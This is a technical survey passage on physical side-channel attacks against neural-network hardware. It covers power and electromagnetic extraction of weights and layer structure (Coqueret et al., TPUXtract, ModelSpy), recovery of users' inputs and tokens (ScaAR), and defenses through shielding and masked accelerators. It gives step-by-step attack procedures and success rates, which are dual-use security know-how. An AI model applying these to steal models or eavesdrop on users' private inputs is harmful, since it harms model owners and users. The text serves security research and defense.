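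Larger and deeper models are harder to copy. GPT-3, from 2020, had 96 layers, and Horvath and colleagues consider computing power the main obstacle to extracting every layer. The failed noise-free attack on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 GPU-hours, which would have cost more than $5,000 to rent. At the same cost per weight, attacking a model with a billion weights would cost nearly $500,000, and realistic noise would multiply that. The attacker also can't freely choose a language model's inputs. The attack in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) targets the model's output and its users' prompts instead of its weights.

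### Combining measurements with queries

Attackers can use a side channel in ways other than correlation. Another line of research extracts weights by giving a model carefully chosen inputs and studying its outputs. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compared this to breaking a cipher by choosing the messages it encrypts.

The method relies on the point at which ReLU switches between zero and a positive output. There, the neuron's total is exactly zero. Suppose a neuron with two inputs switches at (1, 1) and at (3, 2). Both points satisfy

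$$x_1 - 2x_2 + 1 = 0$$

so the two weights and the bias are in the ratio 1 : −2 : 1. The overall scale doesn't matter, because the next layer can compensate for it, but the attacker still has to find out which side of the line switches the neuron on. A neuron with $n$ weights and a bias takes at least $n$ such points.

Early versions of the attack found the switching points from tiny changes in the model's confidence scores, and needed those scores at very high precision. Later versions need only the model's final label, but they have been tested only on fully connected networks. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) shows that max pooling can hide the switching points from an attacker who sees only labels.

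Their own attack reads the switch from electromagnetic traces:

1. The attacker finds one input that switches a neuron on and another that switches it off. He doesn't need to know which is which, because a clustering algorithm sorts the traces into two groups.
2. He tests the input halfway between them, keeps the half that contains the switching point, and repeats. This takes about 40 tests per point.
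3. He collects enough points to solve for the neuron's weights, up to their scale and sign.
4. After doing this for the whole layer, he assumes that one of the two groups means "on". If he is wrong, the equations for the next layer no longer fit, and he swaps the groups.
5. He uses the finished layer to calculate the inputs to the next one. The last layer has no ReLU, so he trains a replacement on the labels he has collected.

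The attack by Coqueret and colleagues needs neither confidence scores nor a practice device. Their copy of a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters gave the same label as the original for 93.2% of test images. Their copy of a small convolutional network with 5,234 parameters matched on 88.4%. Most of the disagreement came from the last layer. When they replaced the convolutional copy's last layer with the original's, agreement rose to 99.56%.

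These results assume that a single trace always shows correctly whether a neuron is on. On the measured microcontroller, a single trace was correct 85.9% of the time. At that rate, only 0.2% of the switching points would be correct after 40 tests in a row. A majority vote over 13 traces raises the accuracy of each test above 99.9% and the share of correct points to about 96%. But the larger network took about 67 million queries, so recording 13 traces for each would require almost 900 million recordings.

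Errors also build up more than in the simulations by Qaiss and colleagues. In the convolutional network, the largest weight error grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer. This is probably because CPA picks each weight from a fixed list of values, so it can still find the right one from slightly wrong inputs, while solving equations passes every small error on.

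The microcontroller processes its neurons one after another, which lets the attacker isolate a single ReLU. Coqueret and colleagues expect this to be harder on GPUs and other parallel chips, but haven't tried it there. They also leave open whether the attack works on quantized networks. With 8-bit inputs, an attacker who kept halving the distance to a switching point would soon run out of values in between. Language models pose a similar problem because there is no input halfway between two words. Many of them also use smooth activation functions, which have no sharp switch to find.

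## Recovering a model's structure and its users' inputs

An attacker can often work out a network's structure from a single recording, whereas extracting its weights takes thousands or even millions. Unlike a single weight, a layer occupies the whole chip for thousands of clock cycles, and its type and size determine how long it runs, how much current the chip draws, and how often the chip reads memory.

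For example, suppose a convolutional layer applies $F$ filters of size $k \times k$ to $C$ input channels, and each filter produces an output of $H \times W$ values. The layer takes

$$H \cdot W \cdot C \cdot k^2 \cdot F$$

Doubling the number of filters in a layer doubles its multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), and on a chip that is already fully occupied, this roughly doubles the layer's running time. A pooling layer has no weights and only compares or averages neighboring values, so it leaves a different pattern in the power or electromagnetic trace. Most accelerators run one layer after another, so the patterns appear in the trace in the same order as the layers.

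Parallelism strengthens the signal from each layer, because all the processing elements work on the same layer and their activity adds up. The attacker can also reduce noise by averaging many neighboring points of the trace without losing the pattern. The attacker usually doesn't need to know the input values, since the chip goes through the same layers whatever the input. Recovering the structure is still difficult because there are so many possible networks.

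### TPUXtract: one layer at a time

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, recovered the structure of networks running on Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial accelerator whose internal design Google keeps secret. They considered four main types of layer:

| Layer type | Settings that vary | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 9 filter counts, 6 kernel sizes, 2 activation functions, 2 strides, 2 kinds of padding | 432 |
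| Depthwise convolutional (filters each channel separately) | 6 kernel sizes, 2 activation functions, 2 strides, 2 kinds of padding | 48 |
| Pooling | 6 sizes, maximum or average, 2 strides, 2 kinds of padding | 48 |
| Fully connected | 1 to 1,000 nodes, 5 activation functions | 5,000 |

That makes 5,528 candidates for every layer. A layer's pattern also depends on the layers before it, so an attacker can't record each candidate once and look up the matches. Kurian and colleagues showed this with two networks that had identical pooling layers. The preceding layer had 8 filters in one network and 32 in the other, so the pooling layer in the second network processed four times as many channels and left a very different trace.

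A library of second-layer patterns would need an entry for every combination of first and second layer, or about 31 million. For the last layer of a 28-layer network, it would need about 10¹⁰⁵ entries. Earlier attacks avoided this problem by training a classifier on a limited set of networks, but they failed when the victim's network wasn't in that set.

TPUXtract builds its library during the attack:

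1. The attacker records the emissions of one run of the victim's network.
2. He loads each of the 5,528 possible first layers onto the same kind of chip and records one run of each. These recordings are his templates.
3. He slides every template along the beginning of the victim's trace and calculates the correlation at each position. The highest correlation identifies the layer and the point where it starts.
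4. He builds 5,528 two-layer networks that all begin with the layer he has just identified, and uses them to find the second layer in the same way.
5. He continues until almost nothing is left of the victim's trace.

The earlier layers in the templates are already correct, so each candidate layer receives an input of the right size. The work grows in proportion to the number of layers, and a 28-layer network takes about 155,000 templates. Each layer takes about three hours, so 28 layers take three and a half days, and the largest network tested, with 242 layers, takes about a month.

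Kurian and colleagues tried the attack on 18 networks for tasks such as classifying images and detecting objects. It got 99.91% of the settings right on average and recovered 14 of the networks without error. The errors in the other four were small. In MobileNet V2, for example, the attack got one of 308 settings wrong, finding 963 nodes in a layer that had 965.

TPUXtract recovers a model's layer settings with 99.91% accuracy, but it doesn't recover any weights. In the press release *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, NC State describes this as recreating a stolen model with 99.91% accuracy.

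It also leaves out part of the structure. In 17 of the 18 networks, some connections skip layers and rejoin the main path later, where the chip adds or concatenates the two sets of values. The trace shows where these connections rejoin but not where they began. For additions, the attacker could look for the starting point by setting the weights of earlier layers to zero, one layer at a time, and checking whether the addition draws less power, but this requires tampering with the victim's model. The method doesn't work for concatenations. Kurian and colleagues assumed in their tests that the attacker guessed these connections correctly. A wrong guess didn't affect the recovery of later layers.

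Their attack also assumes favorable conditions. The attacker holds a probe directly over the chip, can load his own networks in place of the victim's, and gets a signal from the device when a run begins. It is also unclear which candidates the tests covered, because the published list contains no 1×1 kernels, which ResNet-50 and the MobileNet family use in many layers.

### ModelSpy: listening from the next room

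ModelSpy, the attack by Xiao and colleagues, recovers a model's structure without touching the computer. The graphics card's memory clock, voltage regulators and memory-refresh circuits emit carrier waves whose strength rises and falls as each layer reads and writes data. Layers change slowly compared with the card's clock, so ModelSpy keeps only 10,000 measurements per second, one for every 100,000 or more clock cycles. This rate is far too low to reveal individual weights, which Kraken's far-field test targeted.

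ModelSpy uses a neural network to label each moment of the signal with a layer type and then estimate that layer's settings. Training it requires many labeled examples, which are slow to produce from radio recordings. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained it first on logs of memory activity from 2,300 networks, which they could collect and label automatically on their own computers. They then needed radio recordings of only 260 networks. Training on the memory logs first raised the share of moments labeled correctly from 92.5% to 97.6%.

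The 97.6% is an average over five consumer graphics cards and 260 networks that were new to ModelSpy. ModelSpy also estimated 94.0% of the layer settings correctly. But the 97.6% counts moments rather than layers, so it gives less weight to short layers, which were harder to recognize. Xiao and colleagues also counted how many layers an attacker would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the result. This averaged 14% of the number of layers in the network. It was under 5% for variants of AlexNet, an early image network, and 20% for the much deeper ResNet-101.

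Accuracy depended more on how well the training matched the victim's computer than on walls:

| Condition | Moments labeled correctly | Settings estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| At 5 meters | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Trained on a card from another generation | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| Trained with PyTorch, victim uses TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |

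(The fourth row averages over all such pairs among the five cards, and the other rows cover only the RTX 3060 Ti.) Training on both software libraries brought the accuracy for TensorFlow back to 95.0%, so an attacker who trains on several possible setups can avoid much of the drop in accuracy. At 7 meters, only 42.3% of moments had the right label.

The victim's computer also processed at least 64 inputs at once in these tests. Large batches make every layer take longer to run, which presumably helps ModelSpy. A single image might pass through a fast card too quickly to leave a clear pattern at 10,000 measurements per second.

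ModelSpy can't recover a model's weights, training data or source code, as Popular Science points out, but the structure it recovers is useful for planning other attacks. Xiao and colleagues trained substitutes for five image networks and used them to create altered images intended to fool the originals. An average of 54% of the images succeeded when the substitutes were built from ModelSpy's results, compared with 31% when the images were made using a mix of standard networks. The 54% rate was close to that for substitutes with exactly the right structure.

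It is less clear how well ModelSpy would work on a large language model. It recovered variants of BERT, an older and fairly small language model, with a layer error rate of about 9%. Xiao and colleagues also recorded signals from a card running Llama, but didn't reconstruct the model's structure. Large models are often spread over several GPUs, whose signals would mix. Several antennas might separate the signals, but the team left this to future work.

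### NVDLA and FPGA accelerators

Researchers have also attacked NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator design. Kurian and colleagues summarize two attacks from 2023 that used power measurements. One recovered only the overall arrangement of layers. In the other, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay also recovered some of the settings, but not the activation functions or the type of pooling. They tested only shallow networks, left out fully connected layers, and had to train many models beforehand.

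Accelerator designs on FPGAs vary between products, so an attacker who wants the weights must first learn the accelerator's number format and how many processing elements work in parallel. Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, recovered these two settings from accelerators generated by FINN, a tool that gives each layer its own circuit. All the layers work at the same time on different inputs, so their patterns overlap in the trace. But the trace still repeats regularly, and does so faster when more elements work in parallel.

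The attacker in this experiment had a voltage sensor on the same FPGA, synchronized with the accelerator. From a single trace, a classifier identified the degree of parallelism with 99.7% accuracy and the number format with 93.7%. Averaging four traces raised both accuracies to 99.96%. The attacker couldn't see or choose the inputs, but averaging still helped because the two settings were the same in every run.

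The task was fairly easy, however. Lomet and colleagues used one five-layer network, which the attacker already knew, with four possible degrees of parallelism and two number formats. Random guessing would have identified the degree of parallelism 25% of the time and the number format 50% of the time. A real design can give each layer its own settings, which would multiply the number of possible combinations.

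### One recording per input

A user's photograph or question typically passes through the chip only once, so an attacker can't average out the noise over many runs, as he can when recovering a weight or a layer.

The attacker gets only one recording, but it contains repeated evidence about each part of the input. In a convolutional layer with 32 filters of size 3×3, a pixel in the middle of the image is multiplied by 288 different weights. If the attacker knows the weights, he can use correlation power analysis to recover the input instead. He guesses the pixel's value, predicts the bit flips for all 288 multiplications, and compares his predictions with 288 points of the same trace. By the rule of thumb $n \approx 28/\rho^2$, 288 points are enough if the correlation is about 0.3, but it was only 0.063 when Li and colleagues extracted weights from a column of just three processing elements.

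The method is therefore best suited to processors that do one multiplication at a time. In *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (2025), Liu, van Hoek and colleagues cite a 2019 attack of this kind, in which Batina and colleagues recovered handwritten digits from an ordinary processor. They also point out that the attacker needs the weights to find the inputs, but normally has to control the inputs to extract the weights. He could get around this by extracting the weights from a device he has bought and then measuring the leakage from someone else's, or by downloading the weights if the product runs a public model.

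### ScaAR: what kind of picture it was

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by recovering only the class of the input, such as "dog" or "truck". Their attack, ScaAR, doesn't require the weights or any knowledge of the chip's design. The attacker runs labeled images on a device like the victim's, records one electromagnetic trace per image, and trains a neural network to predict the label from the trace. The attacker then applies the network to a single trace from the victim's device.

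Each experiment used about 10,000 traces (13,000 for ImageNet-10), with a tenth of them kept for testing. The targets were a Raspberry Pi 3, which is a small general-purpose computer, and a commercial accelerator on an AMD-Xilinx FPGA. Each image set had ten classes, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Device | Target network | Images | Network's own accuracy | Attack's accuracy |
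|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | Fully connected | MNIST digits | 84.2% | 45.6% |
| FPGA | LeNet5 | MNIST digits | 86.4% | 74.5% |
| FPGA | ResNet18 | MNIST digits | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| FPGA | ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 photos | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| FPGA | SqueezeNet | ImageNet-10 photos | 58.1% | 64.5% |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | LeNet5 | CIFAR-10 photos | 72.4% | 96.3% |

The last row is surprising because the attack identified the true class of a photo far more often than the network that processed it. This is possible in principle, since the trace contains information about the network's intermediate results as well as its final answer. But the attack would have had to learn to use that information better than the network does, from only about 9,000 noisy traces. Another possible explanation is a slow change in temperature or background activity, which could reveal the classes if the team recorded one class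 after another.

Two checks on the FPGA make such an artifact less likely there. The attack couldn't recognize any classes when the target was an untrained network, so it doesn't seem to depend on the recording conditions alone. When the researchers dismantled and reassembled their setup and made new recordings, accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 80.0%. Both checks used a small network and MNIST digits, so they don't rule out an artifact in the Raspberry Pi result.

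ScaAR is also untested under some conditions a real attacker would face. The devices ran one task at a time, and Liu and colleagues slowed the Raspberry Pi to 600 MHz so their oscilloscope could keep up. A second copy of the device might leak a little differently from the one used for training.

In a pilot experiment, Liu and colleagues ran Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, on a Raspberry Pi 5. Longer answers produced longer traces, so an eavesdropper can tell roughly how much the model wrote. Each token (a word or word fragment) that a language model produces also becomes part of its next input, so an attack on inputs can reveal the output too. They gave the model the same prompt and compared traces in which it had just produced "H" (as in "Happiness") or "Sad" (as in "Sadness"). The difference exceeded the usual threshold of 4.5 in TVLA, a statistical test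 for leakage.

Telling two known tokens apart using many traces is much easier than using a single trace to identify one token among the tens of thousands in a model's vocabulary. The experiment shows that the emissions depend on the text, but not that anyone could read a private conversation from them.

### Recovering the picture itself

Some attacks on FPGAs try to recover the input image instead of its class. The simplest try to recover only its outline. Multiplications generally draw more power when a pixel value is large, while identical background pixels in a row cause few bit flips and so draw little power. In 2018, Wei and colleagues sorted the pixels of MNIST digits into dark and light by applying a threshold to the power drawn. Moini and colleagues applied a similar idea in 2021 to a network with one-bit weights.

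According to Liu and colleagues, recovering input images this way has worked only on black-and-white digits. Reducing an image to pure black and white barely changes a digit but removes most of the detail from a color photograph. The attacker also has to know enough about the accelerator to find the operation that leaks and to choose the threshold.

Huegle and colleagues (2023) trained a generative network to turn power traces into pictures. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but must know the size and kind of images in advance. The attacker must also average several traces of the same input, and a user who submits a photo once produces only one. When Liu and colleagues tried the method on images more complicated than MNIST digits, they found it hard to reproduce because the generator tended to produce the same few pictures. A generator trained only on digits may also draw a convincing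 but wrong digit.

Liu and colleagues compare eight physical attacks on inputs, including their own, and all eight target images, so there is no comparable evidence for sound. Speech recognition often starts by converting sound into an image-like chart of frequencies over time, which an attacker could try to recover in the same way. But this chart has many shades between loud and quiet, so a simple threshold would probably lose much of the speech.

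### Metal shielding

A metal enclosure is the most direct defense against an attacker with an antenna. Radio waves drive currents in the metal that cancel the wave within a short distance, the skin depth:

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\pi f \mu}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the metal's resistivity, $f$ the frequency and $\mu$ the magnetic permeability. For copper at 5 GHz, near the frequency ModelSpy uses, the skin depth is roughly 0.9 micrometers, so even thin foil attenuates the signal hundreds of times more than it needs to. At 1 kHz the skin depth is about 2 millimeters, so a thin copper sheet does little to stop slowly changing magnetic fields.

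In practice, the waves escape through gaps. A slot about half a wavelength long, or 3 cm at 5 GHz, lets them out easily, and cables can carry the signal out of the enclosure and radiate it. Builders use fine metal mesh over air vents, conductive seals around doors and filters on cables. Powerful GPUs are harder to shield because they need so much cooling. An ordinary computer case isn't enough, since ModelSpy worked from outside one.

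An imperfect shield may be enough to protect against ModelSpy. In open space, signal strength is inversely proportional to distance, so moving from 5 to 7 meters weakens the signal by only about 30%. That same move cut ModelSpy's accuracy from 86.7% to 42.3%. If the same relationship between signal strength and distance holds indoors, a shield that cuts signal strength to a tenth would shrink the range from 6 meters to about 60 cm. An attacker could recover some of the loss with a better antenna. In a preliminary test, Xiao and colleagues received usable signals from more than 10 meters away with a parabolic dish.

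Xiao and colleagues suggest drowning out the signal with radio noise, which could also disrupt nearby Wi-Fi, or running dummy networks alongside the real one, which slows it down. They don't propose shielding. Kurian and colleagues also suggest dummy operations, to disguise the shapes of the layers.

Shielding protects a server room from someone in the corridor, but not from a technician working inside the shielded area. The owner of an edge device can open it. A co-tenant's voltage sensor is already inside the chip, so a metal enclosure has no effect on it.

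## Masking: computing on random shares of the data

Masking defends against an attacker with a probe right over the chip, whom shielding can't stop. The chip splits every sensitive number into random parts, called shares, computes on each share separately, and combines the results only at the end. Its current still depends on the numbers in its registers, but those numbers are random and change with every run.

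Cryptographers introduced masking in the late 1990s to protect cipher keys. A group at NC State adapted it to neural-network hardware in MaskedNet, BoMaNet and ModuloNET, three designs published between 2020 and 2022. All three run small binarized networks, in which every weight is +1 or −1, so they are far simpler than the chips that run language models. Each still illustrates a different difficulty with masking.

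### Two shares of a number

Suppose a chip has to multiply an input of 10 by a secret weight of 3, in 8-bit arithmetic where results wrap around at 256. It draws a random number from 0 to 255, say 200, as one share. The other share is 10 − 200 = −190, which wraps around to 66. The chip multiplies both shares by the weight:

$$3 \cdot 200 \equiv 88, \qquad 3 \cdot 66 \equiv 198, \qquad 88 + 198 \equiv 30 \pmod{256}$$

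This is arithmetic masking. The share 66 is just as random as 200, because every value from 0 to 255 is equally likely whatever the input was. Someone who measures only one of the shares therefore learns nothing about the input.

Masking also protects the weight against correlation power analysis (CPA). The attacker knows that the input is 10, but the circuit multiplies the weight by each of the shares, 200 and 66, which the attacker doesn't know. The next run splits the same input into two different shares, so the partial sums the attacker predicts no longer match the measurements.

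Splitting works for a neuron's whole weighted sum as well as for one product. The chip adds up the products of the first shares and, separately, those of the second shares, then adds the bias to only one of the totals. Each extra share adds about one multiplication per weight, so using two shares roughly doubles the work in this linear part of the network. A designer can build a second copy of the circuit, which takes more area, or use the same circuit twice, which takes more time.

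To split a secret into $d+1$ shares, the chip draws $d$ of them at random and calculates the last one so that all the shares add up to the secret. Any $d$ shares together are then independent of the secret. Two shares give first-order protection, meaning an attacker has to combine information about two values to learn anything about the secret.

### Noise and fresh randomness

An attacker can combine the shares if he can measure them all, and noise determines how hard this is. For a simple estimate, write a secret bit as $s = +1$ or $-1$ and split it into $k$ random signs whose product is $s$. The attacker measures each sign separately, with noise that has $N$ times the variance of the signal, and multiplies the $k$ measurements together. On average the product equals $s$, but multiplying also compounds the noise. The correlation with the secret, and the number of traces needed under the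 earlier rule of thumb, are

$$\rho = (1+N)^{-k/2}, \qquad n \approx \frac{28}{\rho^2} = 28\,(1+N)^k$$

If $N$ is 100, the attacker needs about 2,800 traces without masking, 290,000 with two shares and 29 million with three. The number of traces needed grows exponentially with the number of shares, while the computation for the linear part grows only proportionally.

Without noise, $N$ is zero and extra shares make no difference, since the attacker can read every share exactly and combine them. Masking amplifies existing noise, so it should work better on a chip with a lot of unrelated activity than on a quiet one.

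The chip also needs a constant supply of fresh random numbers. If it used the same mask in every run, the attacker could treat the mask as one more unknown constant and guess it together with the weight. Using one mask for two values is also dangerous, because the mask can cancel out. Suppose a register holds $x \oplus r$ and the chip overwrites it with $y \oplus r$, where ⊕ is exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 when two bits differ. The bits that flip are exactly those where $x$ and $y$ differ, whatever the value of $r$.

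Even a fresh mask fails if the two shares of a secret value $x$ are stored one after the other in the same register. Replacing $r$ with $x \oplus r$ flips as many bits as $x$ has ones, so the current reveals the Hamming weight of $x$. Designers have to keep the shares apart in the physical circuit as well as in the formulas.

### The sign of a hidden total

The activation function is much harder to mask than the weighted sum. ReLU and the sign function used in binarized networks both depend on whether the sum is positive, but the chip holds the sum only as two random shares and must not add them.

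In 8-bit two's complement, a number is negative if its top bit is 1. The shares from the example are 88 (01011000) and 198 (11000110). Their top bits, 0 and 1, don't determine the sign of the total, because it also depends on whether the lower seven bits produce a carry. The lower seven bits have values 88 and 70, which add up to 158. That is more than 127, so there is a carry of 1. The top bit of the total is therefore 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, so the total, 30, is positive.

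The carry depends on every lower bit of both shares. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the bits of the two shares at position $i$, and $c_i$ is the carry coming in, the carry going out is

$$c_{i+1} = a_i b_i \oplus b_i c_i \oplus c_i a_i$$

An ordinary circuit for this formula would combine the two shares and leak, so the chip needs one that computes the carry while keeping every bit in it random.

### Masked AND gates and glitches

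Boolean masking splits a value using XOR instead of addition. A secret bit $a$ becomes two shares, $a_0$ and $a_1$, with $a = a_0 \oplus a_1$. Some operations are easy in this form. To calculate $a \oplus b$, the circuit XORs $a_0$ with $b_0$ and $a_1$ with $b_1$. To invert $a$, it inverts one of the shares.

An AND gate is the difficult case, because its output depends on all four combinations of shares:

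$$a \cdot b = a_0 b_0 \oplus a_0 b_1 \oplus a_1 b_0 \oplus a_1 b_1$$

XORing the four terms directly would leak $b$, because the first two combine to $a_0 b_0 \oplus a_0 b_1 = a_0 \cdot b$. A wire carrying this value is always 0 if $b$ is 0 but is 1 half the time if $b$ is 1, so its average activity reveals $b$. A masked AND gate avoids this by XORing in a fresh random bit $r$ before it combines the terms. BoMaNet uses Elena Trichina's version, which starts with $r$ and XORs the four terms into it one at a time.

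Every intermediate result in this chain is random in theory, but glitches in a real circuit (extra flips that occur when signals arrive at slightly different times) can undo this. As *BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) describes, if the first two products reach their XOR gate before $r$ does, the gate briefly outputs $a_0 \cdot b$, the value that the random bit was supposed to hide. The glitch doesn't affect the final result, but it draws current that can leak this value.

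Designers have two main ways to deal with glitches. One is to put registers in front of the gates, so that signals wait for the clock and arrive together. Domain-oriented masking, which ModuloNET uses, does this systematically. It divides the circuit into one domain per share and calculates

$$c_0 = a_0 b_0 \oplus (a_0 b_1 \oplus r), \qquad c_1 = a_1 b_1 \oplus (a_1 b_0 \oplus r)$$

The terms in brackets mix shares from both domains. The circuit adds $r$ to each one and stores the result in a register before combining it with anything else. Google's OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, also uses this method (Dubey and Aysu, *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware*, 2023).

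The other way is to accept glitches and make them harmless. In a threshold implementation, every part of the circuit works without at least one share of each secret. No order of arrival can then reveal the secret, because one share is always missing. For an AND gate this takes three shares:

$$\begin{aligned} c_0 &= a_1 b_1 \oplus a_1 b_2 \oplus a_2 b_1 \\ c_1 &= a_2 b_2 \oplus a_2 b_0 \oplus a_0 b_2 \\ c_2 &= a_0 b_0 \oplus a_0 b_1 \oplus a_1 b_0 \end{aligned}$$

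The circuit for $c_0$ never receives $a_0$ or $b_0$, and the other two circuits each leave out one share of each input in the same way. This requires a third share for every value. These particular output shares aren't perfectly random on their own, so the circuit has to add fresh random bits before using them again.

To prove that a masked circuit is secure, cryptographers imagine an attacker who can place a limited number of probes on its wires. The circuit is first-order secure if no single probe reveals anything about the secret. The stricter glitch-extended probing model assumes that a probe shows every signal that feeds the wire, back to the last register, which covers any signals a glitch could temporarily combine.

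### MaskedNet: a mask that gives away the sign

*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) describes the first neural-network accelerator built with a defense against power analysis. The accelerator recognizes handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Its weights are +1 or −1, so multiplying a pixel by a weight either keeps or negates the pixel's value. A tree of adders then sums all of a neuron's inputs at once.

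MaskedNet splits each 8-bit pixel $a$ into two shares, a random number $r$ and the difference $a - r$. The accelerator's subtraction doesn't wrap around at 256, so the difference needs a sign bit, and that bit carries information about the pixel even though the share is supposed to be random. If $a$ is 200, the difference is negative only when $r$ is greater than 200, which happens about 21% of the time. If $a$ is 10, it is negative about 96% of the time.

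Dubey and colleagues kept the subtraction and tried to hide the sign bit by computing it with gates that process each bit together with its complement, so that the current stays nearly the same for 0 and 1. This reduced the leak, but after 40,000 traces a statistical test could still distinguish positive shares from negative ones.

For the activation function, MaskedNet calculates the carry with a chain of 19 lookup tables, the small memories from which an FPGA builds its logic. Each table handles one bit position and uses a fresh random bit. To find the most likely digit, the network also has to compare two totals, each in two shares. The circuit rearranges the comparison so that it never adds the shares of the same total:

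$$a_1 + a_2 \ge b_1 + b_2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (a_1 - b_2) + (a_2 - b_1) \ge 0$$

This is again a question about the sign of a sum, so the accelerator can reuse the carry chain.

An attack on the accelerator succeeded after 200 traces with the random numbers switched off, but failed even with 100,000 traces when they were on. A second-order attack, which squared each measurement's distance from the average before calculating the correlation, succeeded with the random numbers on after about 3,700 traces.

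The second-order attack by Dubey and colleagues shows, as they intended, that 100,000 traces were enough to test first-order security. It also shows that masking raised the number of traces an attacker needs from 200 to 3,700, which anyone with the device can record in a short time. The formula above predicts something similar. If an attack on one share takes 200 traces, $1 + N$ is about 7, and an attack on two shares should take about 1,400. The test board had very little noise, and on a noisier device the second share would add much more protection.

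Processing the two shares one after the other increased the running time from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles, or 2.3 times. The number of lookup tables rose 2.7 times. (The paper's abstract gives 2.8 times for latency and 2.3 times for area, which seem to be the wrong way round.)

### BoMaNet: every gate masked

BoMaNet avoids the sign problem by using Boolean masking throughout. It splits each bit of a number, including the sign bit, into two shares. To compute the activation function, the circuit then only has to invert one share of the total's sign bit.

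Addition becomes the difficult part. An ordinary adder can process each arithmetic share separately, but adding two numbers held as Boolean shares requires a masked carry chain. Each bit position needs three masked AND gates and three fresh random bits, and a 20-bit addition takes 100 clock cycles.

Waiting that long would have made the accelerator too slow to use. Its single adder adds one product at a time, and each addition needs the result of the one before. A neuron with 784 inputs would have taken about 79,000 cycles instead of 784. Dubey and colleagues kept the adder busy by interleaving 101 neurons. While the first neuron's sum moves through the adder, the circuit starts on the second neuron, then the third, and returns to the first when its result is ready. They gave each hidden layer 1,010 neurons because that is a multiple of 101.

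With this schedule, masking slows the network by only 3.5%. But the chip has to store 101 running totals, and the circuits for this account for almost two thirds of the added area. The masked adder accounts for only 12% of the added lookup tables. The whole design is 5.9 times as large as the unprotected one.

Dubey and colleagues tested BoMaNet for leakage with TVLA. In two million traces, they found no first-order leak except at the start, while the chip was loading the pixels. They also looked for second-order leaks, which two-share masking doesn't prevent, and found none in one million traces of the full design. But when they tested 32 copies of the masked AND gate on their own, a second-order leak appeared within 500,000 traces, so an attacker could probably find one in the full design with enough measurements.

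Larger tests would be hard to run. One run of the network takes about three million clock cycles, and recording two million traces took a week and 28 terabytes of storage. Designers of masked AES hardware sometimes test with 100 million traces, which Dubey and colleagues estimate would take about a year for this network. Their later paper, *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), adds a light form of shuffling to make second-order attacks harder.

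### ModuloNET: a network that wraps around

*ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) instead changes the network to suit the masking. Developers can retrain a neural network to use different arithmetic, whereas a standard fixes the arithmetic of a cipher. All sums in the network wrap around at 2¹⁵ (32,768), and the masks are random numbers over this whole range. This leaves no separate sign bit to leak and lets ordinary adders process the two shares independently.

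The network must still determine whether a total is positive. ModuloNET treats totals below 16,384 as positive and the rest as negative, so the activation function again depends only on the top bit. This works if the true total is between −16,384 and 16,383. A total outside that range wraps around and gets the wrong sign.

The choice of modulus therefore affects accuracy. On the MNIST digits, ModuloNET classified 64.1% correctly with a modulus of 2¹³, 98.5% with 2¹⁴ and 98.77% with 2¹⁵, compared with 99.04% for an ordinary binarized network. Larger values brought no further improvement. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, ModuloNET reached 87.83%, compared with 88.60% for the ordinary network. The developer has to choose the modulus from sample data, so inputs unlike the samples could still cause totals to wrap around.

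ModuloNET uses both kinds of masking, each where it is cheaper:

1. The chip splits each pixel into two arithmetic shares.
2. Two ordinary adders calculate the weighted sum, one for each share.
3. A masked carry chain finds the top bit of the combined total and produces it in two Boolean shares. This is the activation.
4. A conversion circuit turns the Boolean shares back into arithmetic shares for the next layer.

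Step 2 saves hardware because a second ordinary adder takes 5 to 10 lookup tables, while a Boolean-masked adder of the same width takes about 716.

In step 3, ModuloNET shortens the wait for the carry by working on groups of bits in parallel, an arrangement known as a Kogge–Stone adder. For each position, the circuit calculates whether the two bits produce a carry themselves ($g = ab$) and whether they would pass on a carry from below ($p = a \oplus b$). It then merges neighboring groups:

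$$g = g_\text{high} \oplus p_\text{high}\, g_\text{low}, \qquad p = p_\text{high}\, p_\text{low}$$

The groups double in size at each level, so 15 bits need four levels instead of 15 steps. Every multiplication in these formulas is a masked AND gate with its own random bit.

The conversion in step 4 also needs care. The circuit has Boolean shares with $x = x_0 \oplus x_1$ and needs an arithmetic share $A$ such that $A + x_1 = x$. Calculating $x$ and then subtracting $x_1$ would expose $x$, so the circuit first pads each one-bit share with the same 14 random bits. This makes two 15-bit numbers whose XOR is still the activation. The circuit then does the subtraction bit by bit, from the lowest bit up.

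The lowest bit of $A$ is the lowest bit of $x_0$. If this bit is 0, the subtraction doesn't borrow from the next position, and if it is 1, the borrow equals the lowest bit of $x_1$. The circuit can therefore work out each borrow from the shares and the bits of $A$ it already has, without forming $x$. For the final output, where the network has to compare totals, ModuloNET uses the same kind of circuit to convert arithmetic shares into Boolean ones.

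The table below compares the three designs, with unprotected values before the arrows. The last cost row is the number of logic cells (lookup tables plus flip-flops, which each store one bit) multiplied by the running time.

| | MaskedNet | BoMaNet | ModuloNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the weighted sums | Arithmetic, with a sign bit | Boolean | Arithmetic, modulo 2¹⁵ |
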